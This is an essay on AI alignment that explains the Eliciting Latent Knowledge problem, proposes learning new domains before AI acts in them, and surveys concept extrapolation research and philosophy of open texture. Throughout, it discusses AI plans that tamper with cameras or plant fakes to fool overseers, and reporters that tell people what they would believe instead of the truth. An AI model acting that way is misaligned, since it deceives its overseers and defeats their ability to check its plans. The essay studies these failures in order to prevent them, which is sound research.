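# Expanding the range of determinate human concepts through staged human learning

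## Questions that have no answer yet, and the proposal to learn first

People oversee AI systems largely by asking questions about what those systems have done or will do, such as whether a patient is healthy or whether a town's people still run their own affairs. These questions work because their words fit the situations people have met so far. A powerful AI system may bring about situations that the words don't fit, and then a question can lack an answer even for someone who knows every relevant fact. Staged learning is a proposal that people first learn a new domain well enough for their questions about it to have answers, and only then let AI act there.

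The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. It starts from a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on the theory of alignment. The problem, ELK for short, is how to get an AI to report what it knows about the world, including what its human overseers cannot observe.

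### The diamond vault

In a toy case from Christiano and colleagues, a building called the SmartVault guards a diamond with a vast array of sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People watch predicted videos and judge the outcomes. A second model learns to predict these judgements, and a search procedure tries many action sequences to find one whose predicted video people would like.

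This lets the owner use plans that no person could follow step by step, but it also rewards some very bad ones. Putting a convincing fake on the pedestal, or tampering with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, scores as well as stopping the thief. More cameras would help up to a point, and the paper considers them sensible, but it aims for safety that doesn't depend on the owner's sensors always keeping ahead of the owner's own AI.

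The predictor, however, already has the missing information, because it can only predict what the camera will show after a theft if it takes the theft or the tampering into account somewhere in its computation. The paper therefore adds a reporter, a part of the system that answers human questions from the predictor's world model, the concepts and expected regularities it uses to predict events. If the reporter answers "no" when the owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the owner can reject the plan without learning how the trick works.

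Training an honest reporter is the hard part, because people can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and tampers in obvious ways. Two different reporters would answer all of these correctly. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator searches the points for the diamond and turns its coordinates into "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". A human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree until a plan is good enough to fool the person, which is when the owner needs the truth. When ARC announced the work, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

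### Misled observers and unsettled questions

In a comment on the report, AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar said that two difficulties are easy to confuse. In the first, something misleads the observer about a state of the world that they would fully understand if they could see it. In the second, the state itself does not determine the answer to the question.

The vault mostly illustrates the misled observer. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors, based on physical principles no human understands. People might never work out how the attack was done, but they would still easily understand the idea that the diamond has left the room.

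A contrast in one of the paper's footnotes illustrates an unsettled question. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and takes the real one has plainly committed a robbery. But suppose someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years. The paper calls this a non-central example of robbery and sets it aside. An observer who saw the path of every atom would still have to decide whether the stone on the pedestal is the owner's diamond. They would know the facts but have no rule for applying the words, because nobody had needed one before.

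A question is determinate, in the sense that staged learning requires, when it has a right answer for anyone who understood what was happening, with no further choice about what its words mean. A question can be determinate even if nobody can find the answer. Some readers of the report wondered what "unambiguous" could mean for facts that people cannot check. The reply described a toy universe in which it is fully known what features of the world normally give rise to beliefs about diamonds. Those features may be absent even though nothing the inhabitants could do would ever reveal it. Whether a diamond is present is then a determinate question that the inhabitants can never answer.

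In the same reply, the authors admitted that they had no precise definition of "no ambiguity". They trusted the notion more for judging particular cases than as something to define, though they allowed that a precise definition might yet prove useful. Their research method doesn't require one. It is a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker looks for a case in which it fails. The breaker wins only by showing that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and had the information to do better, so borderline cases never decide a round. Staged learning needs a clearer account of where ambiguity begins, because that is where AI is supposed to stop.

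Kumar's distinction also limits what a perfect reporter could achieve. In the discussion, the authors explained that they always assume some correct translation exists between the AI's way of thinking about the world and the human way, and that the problem is to find it. They are more guarded in the report, where they concede in a footnote that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why one should expect them to exist. The assumption looks safe for a stolen diamond but doubtful for one that someone has rebuilt atom by atom. Translating that outcome as "still there" or as "gone" may fit everything people have said about diamonds equally well, in which case an honest reporter would have no basis for choosing between the two.

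Mark Xu's reply to Kumar raised a practical concern that the world may grow strange faster than people can come to understand it. Xu argued that AI should therefore give people a locally understandable environment in which to deliberate. This is a much weaker requirement than keeping the whole world intelligible. A person in such an environment could still tell whether they had eaten and whether the friend across the table was the real one, and could think about harder matters from there. What AI may do outside the environment is a separate question, and it matters because distant events that nobody understands can have effects inside it. Staged learning is stricter on this point, since AI does not act in a domain until people have learned it.

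### What narrow elicitation leaves out

Christiano and colleagues deal with unsettled questions mainly by excluding them. They restrict their work to narrow elicitation, which is ELK for questions that are already meaningful to people and have unambiguous answers. Such a reporter does not have to resolve disputes over definitions or explain novel concepts. Important events may even happen that people cannot understand or ask about at all. Christiano and colleagues would accept a reporter that attributed such events to chance, as long as "chance" included everything people treat as noise instead of modeling.

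The scope of the restriction therefore depends on what people already have a model of. The authors give the example of tiny machines in the brain of a man named Bob. Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he answers "7" because the machines have influenced one of his neurons. Nobody expects an explanation of such a choice beyond randomness, and the authors accept that explanation from the reporter. Alice then asks Bob for the capital of France. Bob says "Paris", but a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalled such facts, and it has worked out the word and made his neurons produce it. People do have an explanation in mind for this answer, which is that Bob learned it at some point and is reporting it honestly. A reporter that said Bob answered because he learned it in school would be unambiguously wrong.

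This standard is permissive, and machines that can pick Bob's numbers could presumably pick other things for him. The authors know this and treat such influence as a separate problem, which they hope to solve without requiring the reporter to detect it.

### Asking why instead of what

An AI could do a great deal of harm in borderline cases, so it may seem reckless to ignore them. The proposal is to ask why an object seems to be a certain kind of thing, or the same thing as before. That question often has an answer, even though there may be no answer to whether the object really is.

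An AI might describe the world in terms of constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. Christiano and colleagues hold that it should still answer "yes" when a person asks whether a chair is the same one someone was sitting on a minute ago, because the chair's persistence explains, in human terms, why the room at 7:06 looks like the room at 7:05. But somebody might instead have swapped the chair for a lookalike, or replaced it one tiny piece at a time, between 7:05 and 7:06. After piecemeal replacement, people may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, as with the ship of Theseus, whose owners renew every part over the years. The reason it looks the same is not open to dispute in this way. It looks the same because somebody chose the new pieces to match, not because it has been standing there untouched.

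ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* considers the extreme case of a robber who replaces the diamond with a replica that is perfect down to the position of each atom. Examining the stone afterwards would presumably show nothing amiss. But the atoms in a diamond usually keep their arrangement because it is stable under small fluctuations, whereas here the arrangement survived a giant disturbance because the robber engineered that outcome. ARC's strategy is to find the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera and check whether that reason still applies. If it does, ARC is willing to define what the robber did as not stealing the diamond, because in its view the semantics do not matter in the end.

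A strawberry made from scratch is a harder case, because the question of identity has no clear answer from the outset. Suppose that people ask an AI to produce a strawberry on a plate. It is unclear which patterns of atoms count as a strawberry, and Christiano and colleagues do not expect a reporter to know, so they would ask how the object got there. If somebody picked it from a plant, people can follow its history. If the AI assembled it by alien means, the best available explanation may be that the atoms came together at random, or that something happened that humans cannot understand. The AI might also have fabricated the plant, with the correct DNA, so the questioner asks where the plant came from, then the seed, then the plant before that. Eventually the chain reaches a plant that is not in doubt, because it was growing before the AI did anything unusual.

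Tracing causes in this way is good for noticing when something has departed from the familiar course of events, but much less useful for judging whether the departure is good or bad. The owner of a diamond wants nothing to happen to it, so an abnormal history is reason enough to refuse a plan. But a fabricated strawberry may be safe to eat, and a new medicine with an equally unfamiliar history may save lives. An AI that could bring about only things with familiar histories would be safe in one respect, but it could not provide most of the benefits that AI might otherwise bring.

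### Room to grow wiser

Christiano and colleagues hope that AI systems will keep people safe and give them space to "grow up and become wiser", so that people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. One such question is whether an alien form of life matters morally, and the authors think answering it may require concepts that humans do not yet have. In the meantime, they argue, narrow answers may be enough, because if the world is going well, it should be plain that people are alive, healthy and happy. If that becomes ambiguous, something has already gone wrong.

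The hope rests on openly stated assumptions. It has to be relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while AI gains influence on their behalf and keeps their options open. People also have to accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good, and until then do only what current moral views count as the basics. Judgements that nobody can yet make would pass along a chain of delegates, most of them later versions of the people now alive.

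The claim that ambiguity means trouble is persuasive while people still describe the world with their present concepts, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that people will grow. Suppose someone with a failing memory chooses to let a device take over part of the work. Whether this person "remembers" an appointment may be ambiguous by today's standards, yet it would be odd to conclude that something has gone wrong. If AI treats every such ambiguity as a warning, it will block some of the growth it was meant to protect, but if it ignores these ambiguities, the warning is useless. The solution is for people's concepts to change before AI has to judge the new cases.

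### Learning first, in five steps

The situations in which the human questions that matter are determinate make up the determinate range. Staged learning is a procedure for widening it:

1. Hold. AI systems act only inside the present determinate range.
2. Choose a domain just outside the range that people have reason to want opened.
3. Learn it. People study the domain until they have concepts that fit it, with help from AI where they can trust the help.
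4. Test the learning, to find out whether people's questions about the domain have become determinate.
5. Open the domain. AI may now act there, the range is wider, and the procedure starts again from the new boundary.

This ordering is a reconstruction, since Christiano and colleagues do not set it out in their report or in their replies to Kumar. The hold is the best supported step, because it follows from their assumption that AI systems mostly wait for people. They also suggest that in environments so new that human judgement might slowly go astray, an AI could isolate people from some changes or agree with other AIs to change things slowly. For the learning step, they consider using AI to speed up "doing science", their term for all the ordinary ways in which people improve their understanding. But they discuss it as a way to get better training data for the reporter, and they argue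 that it may fail for that purpose because an AI might acquire some knowledge with far less effort than people would need to acquire it through science. The test has no counterpart in the report, and a rule for opening a domain is at most implicit in the plan of deferring to wiser people.

The machines in Bob's brain illustrate the steps. At first, AI is not allowed to put such machines into anyone. People then choose the domain, perhaps because they want a treatment for memory loss, and study how the machines interact with neurons. They might learn to distinguish machines that strengthen a signal the brain was already sending from machines that supply their own. "Did Bob answer from memory?" could have been unanswerable when a machine did half the work of recall. With the new distinction, the question may acquire an answer, or people may drop it in favour of two questions that each have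 one. A test would give people who have learned the domain unfamiliar cases, along with all the facts, and check whether they still have to choose what the words mean. If they do not, AI is allowed to begin building and placing the machines, and the reporter has to answer questions about them in the new terms.

Even in this example, people can hardly learn what the machines do to a brain if nobody has ever built such a machine, so learning requires some action in a domain that is still closed. Small trials under human control seem like the natural exception, but how small they must be depends on the domain. A trial on a dish of neurons is easier to contain than a trial of a new form of government.

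Staged learning does not remove the need to solve ELK. An AI that conceals what it does could act outside the range while every camera shows it holding still, and conceptual progress would not expose this. But even an honest reporter cannot give a true answer to a question that has no determinate answer. Kumar's two difficulties therefore need separate remedies. The hold in the first step depends on both remedies, because people must be able to tell where the range ends and whether the AI has stayed inside it.

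## Why an AI cannot simply extend human concepts from old answers

Staged learning is slow because people have to do the learning. A quicker alternative is for people to label the cases they understand and have an AI infer from those labels how to answer the same question in cases nobody understands yet. Image classifiers do something similar when they sort new photographs, but the stakes are different here because people would approve plans based on answers they could not check.

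In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Flint and colleagues argued that no method can safely extend human concepts from a limited set of old labels alone. They looked for a proof that this is impossible but said they had not found one. Their argument is still useful because the objections to it help show what old labels contain and lack.

### Two guarantees

The argument concerns a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and a set of cases in which it has an objective answer. The easy set consists of the cases that people can label without error and can recognise as ones they can label without error. People may also answer other cases correctly, but if they cannot tell which ones, they cannot rely on those labels. For the vault, Flint and colleagues suggest an easy set of plans that use only one actuator. In another of their examples, a system translates Hungarian essays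 into English and the question is whether an essay is about astrology. The easy set there contains essays written in a child's vocabulary.

Flint and colleagues keep ELK's predictor and reporter, and they require two guarantees from any automatic method for finding the reporter:

- **Safety.** If the labels from the easy set contain no errors, the reporter never answers YES when the truth is NO. It may answer NO when the truth is YES.
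- **Generalisation.** The reporter correctly answers YES in at least one case outside the easy set.

Each guarantee is trivial to meet without the other. A reporter that always answers NO is perfectly safe, and one that answers at random will sometimes be right about a new case. The safety guarantee rules out only mistaken YES answers because people act on a YES, whereas a mistaken NO only leads them to pass up a good plan.

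Flint and colleagues also make the task easier than it would be in practice. They require a method to succeed only when the predictor already computes something close to the answer, so that a simple function of its internal values, such as the average activity of two particular neurons, would satisfy both guarantees. A method therefore does not count as failing when the predictor lacks the relevant knowledge.

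### From one new case to all of them

The generalisation guarantee looks modest, since it asks for only one new case. Combined with the safety guarantee, it allows the following procedure:

1. People label cases from the easy set, and the method finds a reporter that meets both guarantees.
2. The reporter answers YES in a case outside the easy set, perhaps a plan that uses two actuators. The safety guarantee means that this answer is correct.
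3. The case joins the easy set with the label YES. The larger set still contains no errors, and running the reporter is enough to recognise the new member.
4. Engineers train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and apply the method to the larger set. The new reporter answers YES in at least one case outside that set, and the procedure returns to step 2.

The combined system answers YES whenever any of its reporters does. No reporter ever gives a false YES, so the combined system doesn't either. If engineers can always find a suitable predictor for the next, larger set, they can repeat the procedure until it covers every case. Labels for plans with one actuator would then be enough to answer the question for plans of any complexity.

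Flint and colleagues present the procedure as a reason to doubt that any method can meet both guarantees, not as a recommendation. They find it implausible that so few labels could settle so much. But this implausibility does not prove a contradiction, and they also concede that they have not shown that the procedure would ever reach its end point.

One reader showed that a method could keep improving forever and still gain very little. Suppose a classifier handles essays of up to 100,000 characters. A simple rule can extend it by deleting the last character of any longer essay that ends in a blank space, then trying again. Each round adds essays with one more trailing blank, so the improvements never run out, yet the final result is only a classifier that ignores trailing blanks. Flint accepted the point and suggested that the guarantee might have to require each round to cover some fixed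 share of the remaining cases. That requirement is much stronger, and a useful method could fail it.

### Evidence and errors

Several readers objected that the procedure cannot create evidence. If a learner has already drawn every conclusion that the original labels support, it cannot learn more from labels it produces itself. Flint agreed, and said this intuition was the main reason for writing up the argument. But he pointed out that the objection leaves open how much the original labels support. They might contain enough information to fix the concept everywhere, in which case the rounds would be stages in one long calculation. Similarly, a long mathematical proof can reach conclusions that nobody saw in its axioms, even though it adds nothing to them.

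Another reader proposed a more direct argument for impossibility. Two possible worlds could agree on every labelled case but disagree about some further case. The labels cannot determine which world is real, so a reporter that must never give a false YES has to answer NO in that further case. Flint worried that this argument would rule out all statistical learning, since a person who labels photographs of cats and dogs could always have had some other distinction in mind. This objection is a fair defence of ordinary learning but a weaker defence of the safety guarantee. A cat classifier can rely on what people probably meant because they can tolerate occasional errors, but a reporter that must never give a false YES cannot rely on a probable meaning.

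Even a small error rate compounds as cases are added. If each added label has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 added cases contain no error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. One reader considered a system with 20 on-off actuators, which has about a million possible states, and supposed that half of them were safe. With an error rate of 1 in 1,024, the chance of adding all the safe states without a mistake is less than 1 in 10²²². Even this estimate is optimistic, because a wrong label becomes training data for the next reporter and may cause further mistakes.

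Flint suggested training several predictors and reporters on data from cameras, microphones and laser scanners, and accepting a YES only if all the reporters agree. If two reporters each give a false YES in 1 case out of 100, and their errors are independent, they will both give one in only 1 case out of 10,000. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because the reporters learn from labels of the same cases. If those labels don't determine what counts as the diamond, adding microphones will not resolve the ambiguity.

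A simpler repair is to give the reporter's guesses less weight than the original labels. The reporter's confidence would then fall as it moved away from the easy set, until it was too low to act on. This removes the strange result but gives up the unlimited extension that made the quick alternative attractive.

### Letting the reporter say "ambiguous"

The argument also assumes that the question has an answer in every case, which one reader thought unnecessary. A reporter could answer the easy cases and some of the harder ones that are still clear, and say "ambiguous" about the rest, such as a diamond that somebody has taken apart and put back together molecule by molecule. A planner that accepts only a clear YES would then steer towards outcomes in which the diamond is plainly safe. Similarly, people can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without first deciding whether every possible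 arrangement of molecules is a person.

A related objection is more serious for the argument as Flint and colleagues wrote it. They begin with a set of cases that all have objective answers, but to explain why the final result is implausible, they use situations so unfamiliar that people would have to adjust their concepts. Those situations should not have been in the set. Without them, a reporter that answered every remaining case would be remarkable, but it would no longer have to settle what human words mean.

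The remaining difficulty is finding the boundary between cases that have answers and cases that don't. The easy set is a poor guide because every case in it has an answer. Another reader suggested that a machine might safely add cases that follow logically from the labelled ones. That would help fill in the range people already have, but staged learning is meant to extend the range to new domains, where the machine would need a way to determine where to stop.

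### Values in the revision of concepts

Flint and colleagues believe that knowing when to stop requires knowledge of human values. The central claim, as put by Robert Miles, an AI safety educator who had discussed the problem with Flint, is that people revise their concepts when they meet a sufficiently new situation, and that how they revise them depends partly on their values. But ELK is designed to avoid questions of value. Its training questions are about facts such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and people decide for themselves whether a plan is good. A machine could therefore learn people's present concepts perfectly and still be unable to predict the revised ones.

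Flint gives the example of a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, for both legal and practical reasons. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the local licence. The organisers had all the facts but still had to decide how to fit this pilot into their scheme, and there was more than one sensible way to do it. An organiser mainly worried about the law might have chosen differently from one mainly worried about crashes.

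A reader replied that a learner can use the old cases to recognise a new kind of case. If every earlier pilot had both a licence and experience, or neither, the learner can notice that the newcomer has only one and decline to answer. This seems right for the pilot, but it depends on the learner tracking the relevant features. The newcomer also has a different name from all the earlier pilots, and the learner shouldn't decline to answer because of that.

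Flint gives a harder case, in which a robot surgeon finds a plan to turn a pet dog's entire body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work as before, but the dog would starve. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the mirrored body would be incompatible with all the food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would ask whether the dog would be healthy, approve the plan, and be baffled when the dog died a few days later, and even an autopsy would show normal organs.

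Nobody would mind if the diamond were reflected. Moving or rotating the dog or the diamond would also be harmless, and a system would have to learn this to be useful. Geometrically, reflection is about as simple as rotation. It matters for the dog because people want the dog to live, but it would spoil nothing they want from a diamond. A programmer could forbid mirror images, but Flint expects that another transformation would then cause the same problem. A general rule against straying too far from the labelled cases would need a measure of distance that puts the reflected dog far from those cases and the rotated dog close to them.

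Part of the owner's problem is not knowing whether the dog will be able to eat. That question has a plain answer, which an honest reporter would give if asked. Values help pick out this fact, among countless others about the plan, as one the owner would want to know. They matter again once the owner knows it, because people could reasonably disagree about whether an animal with perfect organs and nothing to eat is healthy. The example supports Miles, but it also suggests that people may have to discover a fact before they can decide how to use the word "healthy".

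### Armstrong's case for concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at Aligned AI, is more hopeful. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he calls the breakdown of old concepts "model splintering" and proposes concept extrapolation, in which a machine extends them to new kinds of cases. He points out that concepts often survive this. The concept of energy changed when relativity replaced Newtonian physics, but it had one clear successor. Temperature had at least two successors, because physicists now define it by the relation between energy and entropy, while people still use the word for how hot or cold something feels.

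Armstrong's method begins by producing several candidates for what the labels might have meant. He illustrates it with images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, in which a pair of zeros has the label "zero" and a pair of ones has the label "one". A classifier could read the top digit, the bottom digit or any single curve of either, and the labels fit all of these readings equally well. New images help even if nobody labels them, because they show which features no longer occur together. If many show a zero above a one, the distinction between the top and bottom digits matters. If they combine half of one digit with half of another, different distinctions matter. The machine then needs to consider only the candidates that disagree about the new images.

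The AI still has to decide what to do with those candidates. It could ask a person, but Armstrong regards this as a stopgap for current systems. It could also act cautiously across all the candidates. He notes that few people could say how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but almost any answer would lead to a world with both art and living people. This caution works because people usually value each further gain a little less, so an AI can satisfy several preferences reasonably well. It fails when two candidates have directly opposed goals. Armstrong thinks that choosing among the candidates is often a smaller problem than getting the right one onto the list.

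He told AXRP that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must work or that it must fail. One of his favourite successes is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which few of the original signers intended. This is good evidence that a concept can extend well beyond its first uses, but weaker evidence that a machine could extend it from old labels, because people did so through generations of political argument and had to make new decisions along the way.

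### Tests with coins, birds and diamonds

Armstrong's group later tested the approach in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level full of obstacles to reach a coin (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023, *CoinRun*). During training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so the reward fits getting the coin and going right equally well. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, an agent with standard training collected it in 59.1% of levels, hardly better than the 55.5% for a simple program that always moved right. In one level the agent kept jumping against the far wall with the coin behind it.

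Their own agent first explored 50 of the new levels without reward and used these observations to produce two candidate goals, which matched the coin and the right-hand wall. An agent that pursued the average of the two collected the coin in 65.4% of levels. This rose to 71.7% when a person looked at one picture for each goal and chose between them. The machine did the more laborious part, but it used observations from the new environment and did best when a person chose the goal.

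More varied training can have a similar effect. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere. This small change extended the agents' behavior a long way, but someone had to know to vary the coin's position.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, define the task formally. The machine has labelled examples from an old set of situations and unlabelled examples from a new one, and it must reproduce a particular human concept in the new one. If two concepts agree on all the old examples, Daniels and colleagues say, the labels do not determine which is correct. Their algorithm therefore trains several classifiers at once, all of which must fit the old labels. It finds the new examples on which the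 classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree there more confidently. People can then use a few new labels to choose the classifier they want. Lee, Yao and Finn (2023), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, had developed a similar two-stage method, which also needs extra information for the final choice.

The algorithm can work well if people give it a suitable estimate of how often the competing concepts disagree in the new situations, but they may not know this in advance. One test used photographs of birds in which the type of bird tends to match the background. Standard training identified the type correctly in 84.7% of photographs overall and 51.1% of those in the group it handled worst. With one estimate, the new algorithm raised these figures to 92.8% and 70.9%. With another, the figure for the worst group was only 53.9%. Daniels and colleagues offer a way to set the estimate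 from the data but describe their rule as somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about features that have nothing to do with the intended concept.

Similar methods have the same weakness. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2024) examines methods that generate several candidate hypotheses and finds that the best learning algorithm depends on the unlabelled data. Using the second-best algorithm reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points in standard tests, and generating more candidates did not fix this.

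Daniels and colleagues also tested their algorithm on a simulated version of the diamond vault, where it had to distinguish real successes from cases in which an agent had tampered with the measurements. A score of 1 means that every real success ranks above every fake. The best existing method scored 0.985, and the new algorithm came within about 0.01 of that without using any measurements from situations where tampering was possible. This is encouraging for the case of the misled observer, who would recognize a theft if they saw one. But the researchers had also built in the knowledge that the agent never tampers when the diamond is actually safe, and the algorithm used this to choose between classifiers whenever two disagreed.

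### What correct feedback leaves open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that even flawless feedback can be insufficient. It models an AI's training with a causal influence diagram, a graph of the facts in an environment, the agent's decisions and the score the agent receives, with arrows showing what influences what. People cannot observe some of the facts, so no arrow goes directly from those facts to the score.

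Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who sincerely repeats a linesman's mistake is therefore honest but not truthful. The researchers prove that, in suitable environments, truthfulness and honesty coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations are enough to identify the truth. It would then seem reasonable to reward correct answers and expect honesty to follow.

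The next results explain why this may fail. Let *Y* be the truth, *E* the evaluator's verdict and *D* the agent's answer. The trainers want the agent to aim for *D* = *Y*, but the feedback rewards *D* = *E*.

If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all changes of circumstance will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, *E* always agrees with *Y*, so the feedback rewards an agent that aims to give the evaluator's answer exactly as much as one that aims to give its own best guess. The two agents would still behave differently in any situation outside training where the evaluator would be wrong. A training method that does not favour one equally capable agent over another may therefore produce one that simulates the evaluator. For example, a software engineer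 might label a thousand pieces of code without error. The agent may have learned to recognise correct code, or code that the engineer would call correct, and the difference will appear only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find.

This proof confirms the worry about human simulators that Christiano and colleagues raised in 2021, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such training may produce the wrong agent, but not how likely this is, and it does not cover methods that can favor honest agents, perhaps by examining their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the people and the agent describe the world with the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them, so the proof does not apply to the rebuilt diamond or the mirror-imaged dog. Even for questions that already have answers, correct answers in the easy cases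 need not lead to correct answers in the hard ones.

### New observations and new decisions

People who learn a new domain have access to evidence that the old labels do not contain. Advocates of concept extrapolation also stress the need for new evidence, and *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes retraining on new data during use as essential. Someone who wanted to understand mirror-image biology could put a few mirror-image cells in a dish, give them ordinary nutrients and see that the cells fail to grow. A machine could run the same experiment, so the need for new observations does not by itself show that people must do the learning.

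Deciding what a concept means is harder to hand over to an AI. Once the facts are known, someone still has to decide whether "healthy" applies to an animal that can live only on food that does not exist. An AI might try to predict what people would decide, but it would need evidence about their values, and the old answers to factual questions were chosen to exclude such evidence.

The AI could also ask people, as in CoinRun, where one choice between two pictures was enough because anyone can tell a coin from a wall. But pictures of the ordinary dog and the mirror-imaged dog would both show a healthy-looking animal. To choose sensibly between them, the owner would first have to learn that molecules have a handedness and that the handedness of a dog's food has to match the dog's own.

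## How learning gives a question an answer

The owner of the mirror-imaged dog could learn all about the handedness of molecules and still not know whether to call the dog healthy. Whether a word applies to something depends on how people use the word as well as on the facts, and the established use may not cover a new case. The question then has no answer until people extend or change that use. Philosophers of language disagree about how often this happens, and about whether people who go on to give an answer are still answering the original question.

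### Open texture

In 1945 Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher working in Oxford, described how a word's established use may not settle whether the word applies to something. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) reports that his German term meant the porosity of concepts and that the philosopher William Kneale suggested the English name "open texture". *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies.

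In Waismann's first example, someone sees a cat, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the animal grows gigantic, or dies and comes back to life. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and nothing anyone has said about cats so far settles which.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People use vague words like "heap" and "pink" inconsistently even in everyday cases, but they can fix this by agreeing on a rule, for instance that a man is tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. Rules can't eliminate open texture, because nobody knows in advance where a gap will appear, and a definition revised to cover one unforeseen case may not cover the next. Chemists could define gold precisely by its spectrum, for example, but Waismann imagined a substance that passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation.

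Real gaps do appear, as in the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of "mother". Nobody found the word vague until technology made it possible for one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the fetus. Shapiro and Roberts say that the normal use of such a word rests on a presupposition, in this case that the same woman does both. When the presupposition fails, people can decide the new case one way or the other, let the word have several senses, or coin new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother".

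Many gaps in the meanings of words do no harm, even when people ask questions about an unfamiliar domain. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that scientific terms usually have imprecise definitions, but that this seldom leaves open what they refer to. If he is right, most words will be safe to use in a new domain, and people will have to work on the meanings of only a few. However, Papineau is writing about terms that get their meaning from theories, and imprecision may matter more for words like "healthy" or "remember".

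People can also mistake a lack of knowledge for a gap in a concept. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for failing to separate what words mean from what people can know. Someone who sees a giant cat may be unsure what it is because they have not examined it, and an examination might settle the matter. Kumar's distinction between misled observers and unsettled questions guards against the same confusion.

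### Finding what a word was tracking

In the least disruptive kind of learning, people discover what a word they already use refers to. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. Under narrow elicitation, the AI need not teach them about viruses, but if ten people fall ill after a party and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for such clusters, it should tell them that miasma was present. "Miasma" should refer to whatever actually causes these clusters.

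A bioterrorist might instead get the guest list and poison everyone on it. The overseers might again infer that miasma was to blame, but this time the AI should say that it was not, because the poisoning only happens to produce the same pattern.

On this view, "Was there miasma at the party?" has an answer before anyone has heard of a virus, and learning lets people see why the answer is right. Christiano and colleagues are cautious about this view. They say the boundaries are fuzzier here than in their case of the replaced chair, because the overseers' model of miasma is less accurate. They would never treat a miasma case as a compelling example of a reporter failing, and they consider what the reporter ought to say a philosophical problem rather than a machine learning problem.

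The history of medicine justifies the caution. Nineteenth-century doctors also blamed miasma for cholera, which spreads mainly through contaminated water, and for malaria, which spreads through mosquito bites. No single thing caused all the diseases blamed on miasma, and people today say that miasma does not exist, not that it turned out to be a virus, a bacterium and a parasite. By contrast, chemists now define gold by its atomic number instead of its spectrum, yet Shapiro and Roberts remark that it intuitively seems to have been the same concept all along. The difference may be one of degree, since nearly everything people believed about gold survived the change, while much of what they believed about miasma did not.

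Losing the word did little harm because people's most important questions did not depend on it. The question of whether boiling the water would prevent cholera had an answer in 1850, and someone who believed in miasma could have understood that answer.

### Splitting a concept

Learning may also reveal that one word has been doing two jobs. In Newton's physics, a body's mass stays the same however fast the body moves, and its momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that no single quantity does both. The proper mass, *m*₀, stays the same at every speed. The quantity that gives the momentum when multiplied by the velocity is the relativistic mass:

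*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. For a body with a proper mass of one kilogram moving at 300 metres per second, the relativistic mass exceeds the proper mass by about half a billionth of a gram, so Newton's followers had no reason to choose between them. But at 60% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 1.25 kilograms.

The philosopher Hartry Field asked in 1973 whether Newton's followers had been talking about proper mass or relativistic mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered that no fact determines this, and that their word "mass" partially referred to both. A sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. "A cannonball has more mass than an apple" is therefore true, and "A cannonball has no mass" is false. "A body keeps the same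 mass as it speeds up" is true of proper mass but false of relativistic mass, so when a Newtonian said it, it was neither true nor false.

Once physicists have both concepts, they can ask the question about each and get an answer. Most of them now reserve "mass" for proper mass, but one could make about as good a case that the Newtonians meant the quantity that gives the momentum as that they meant proper mass.

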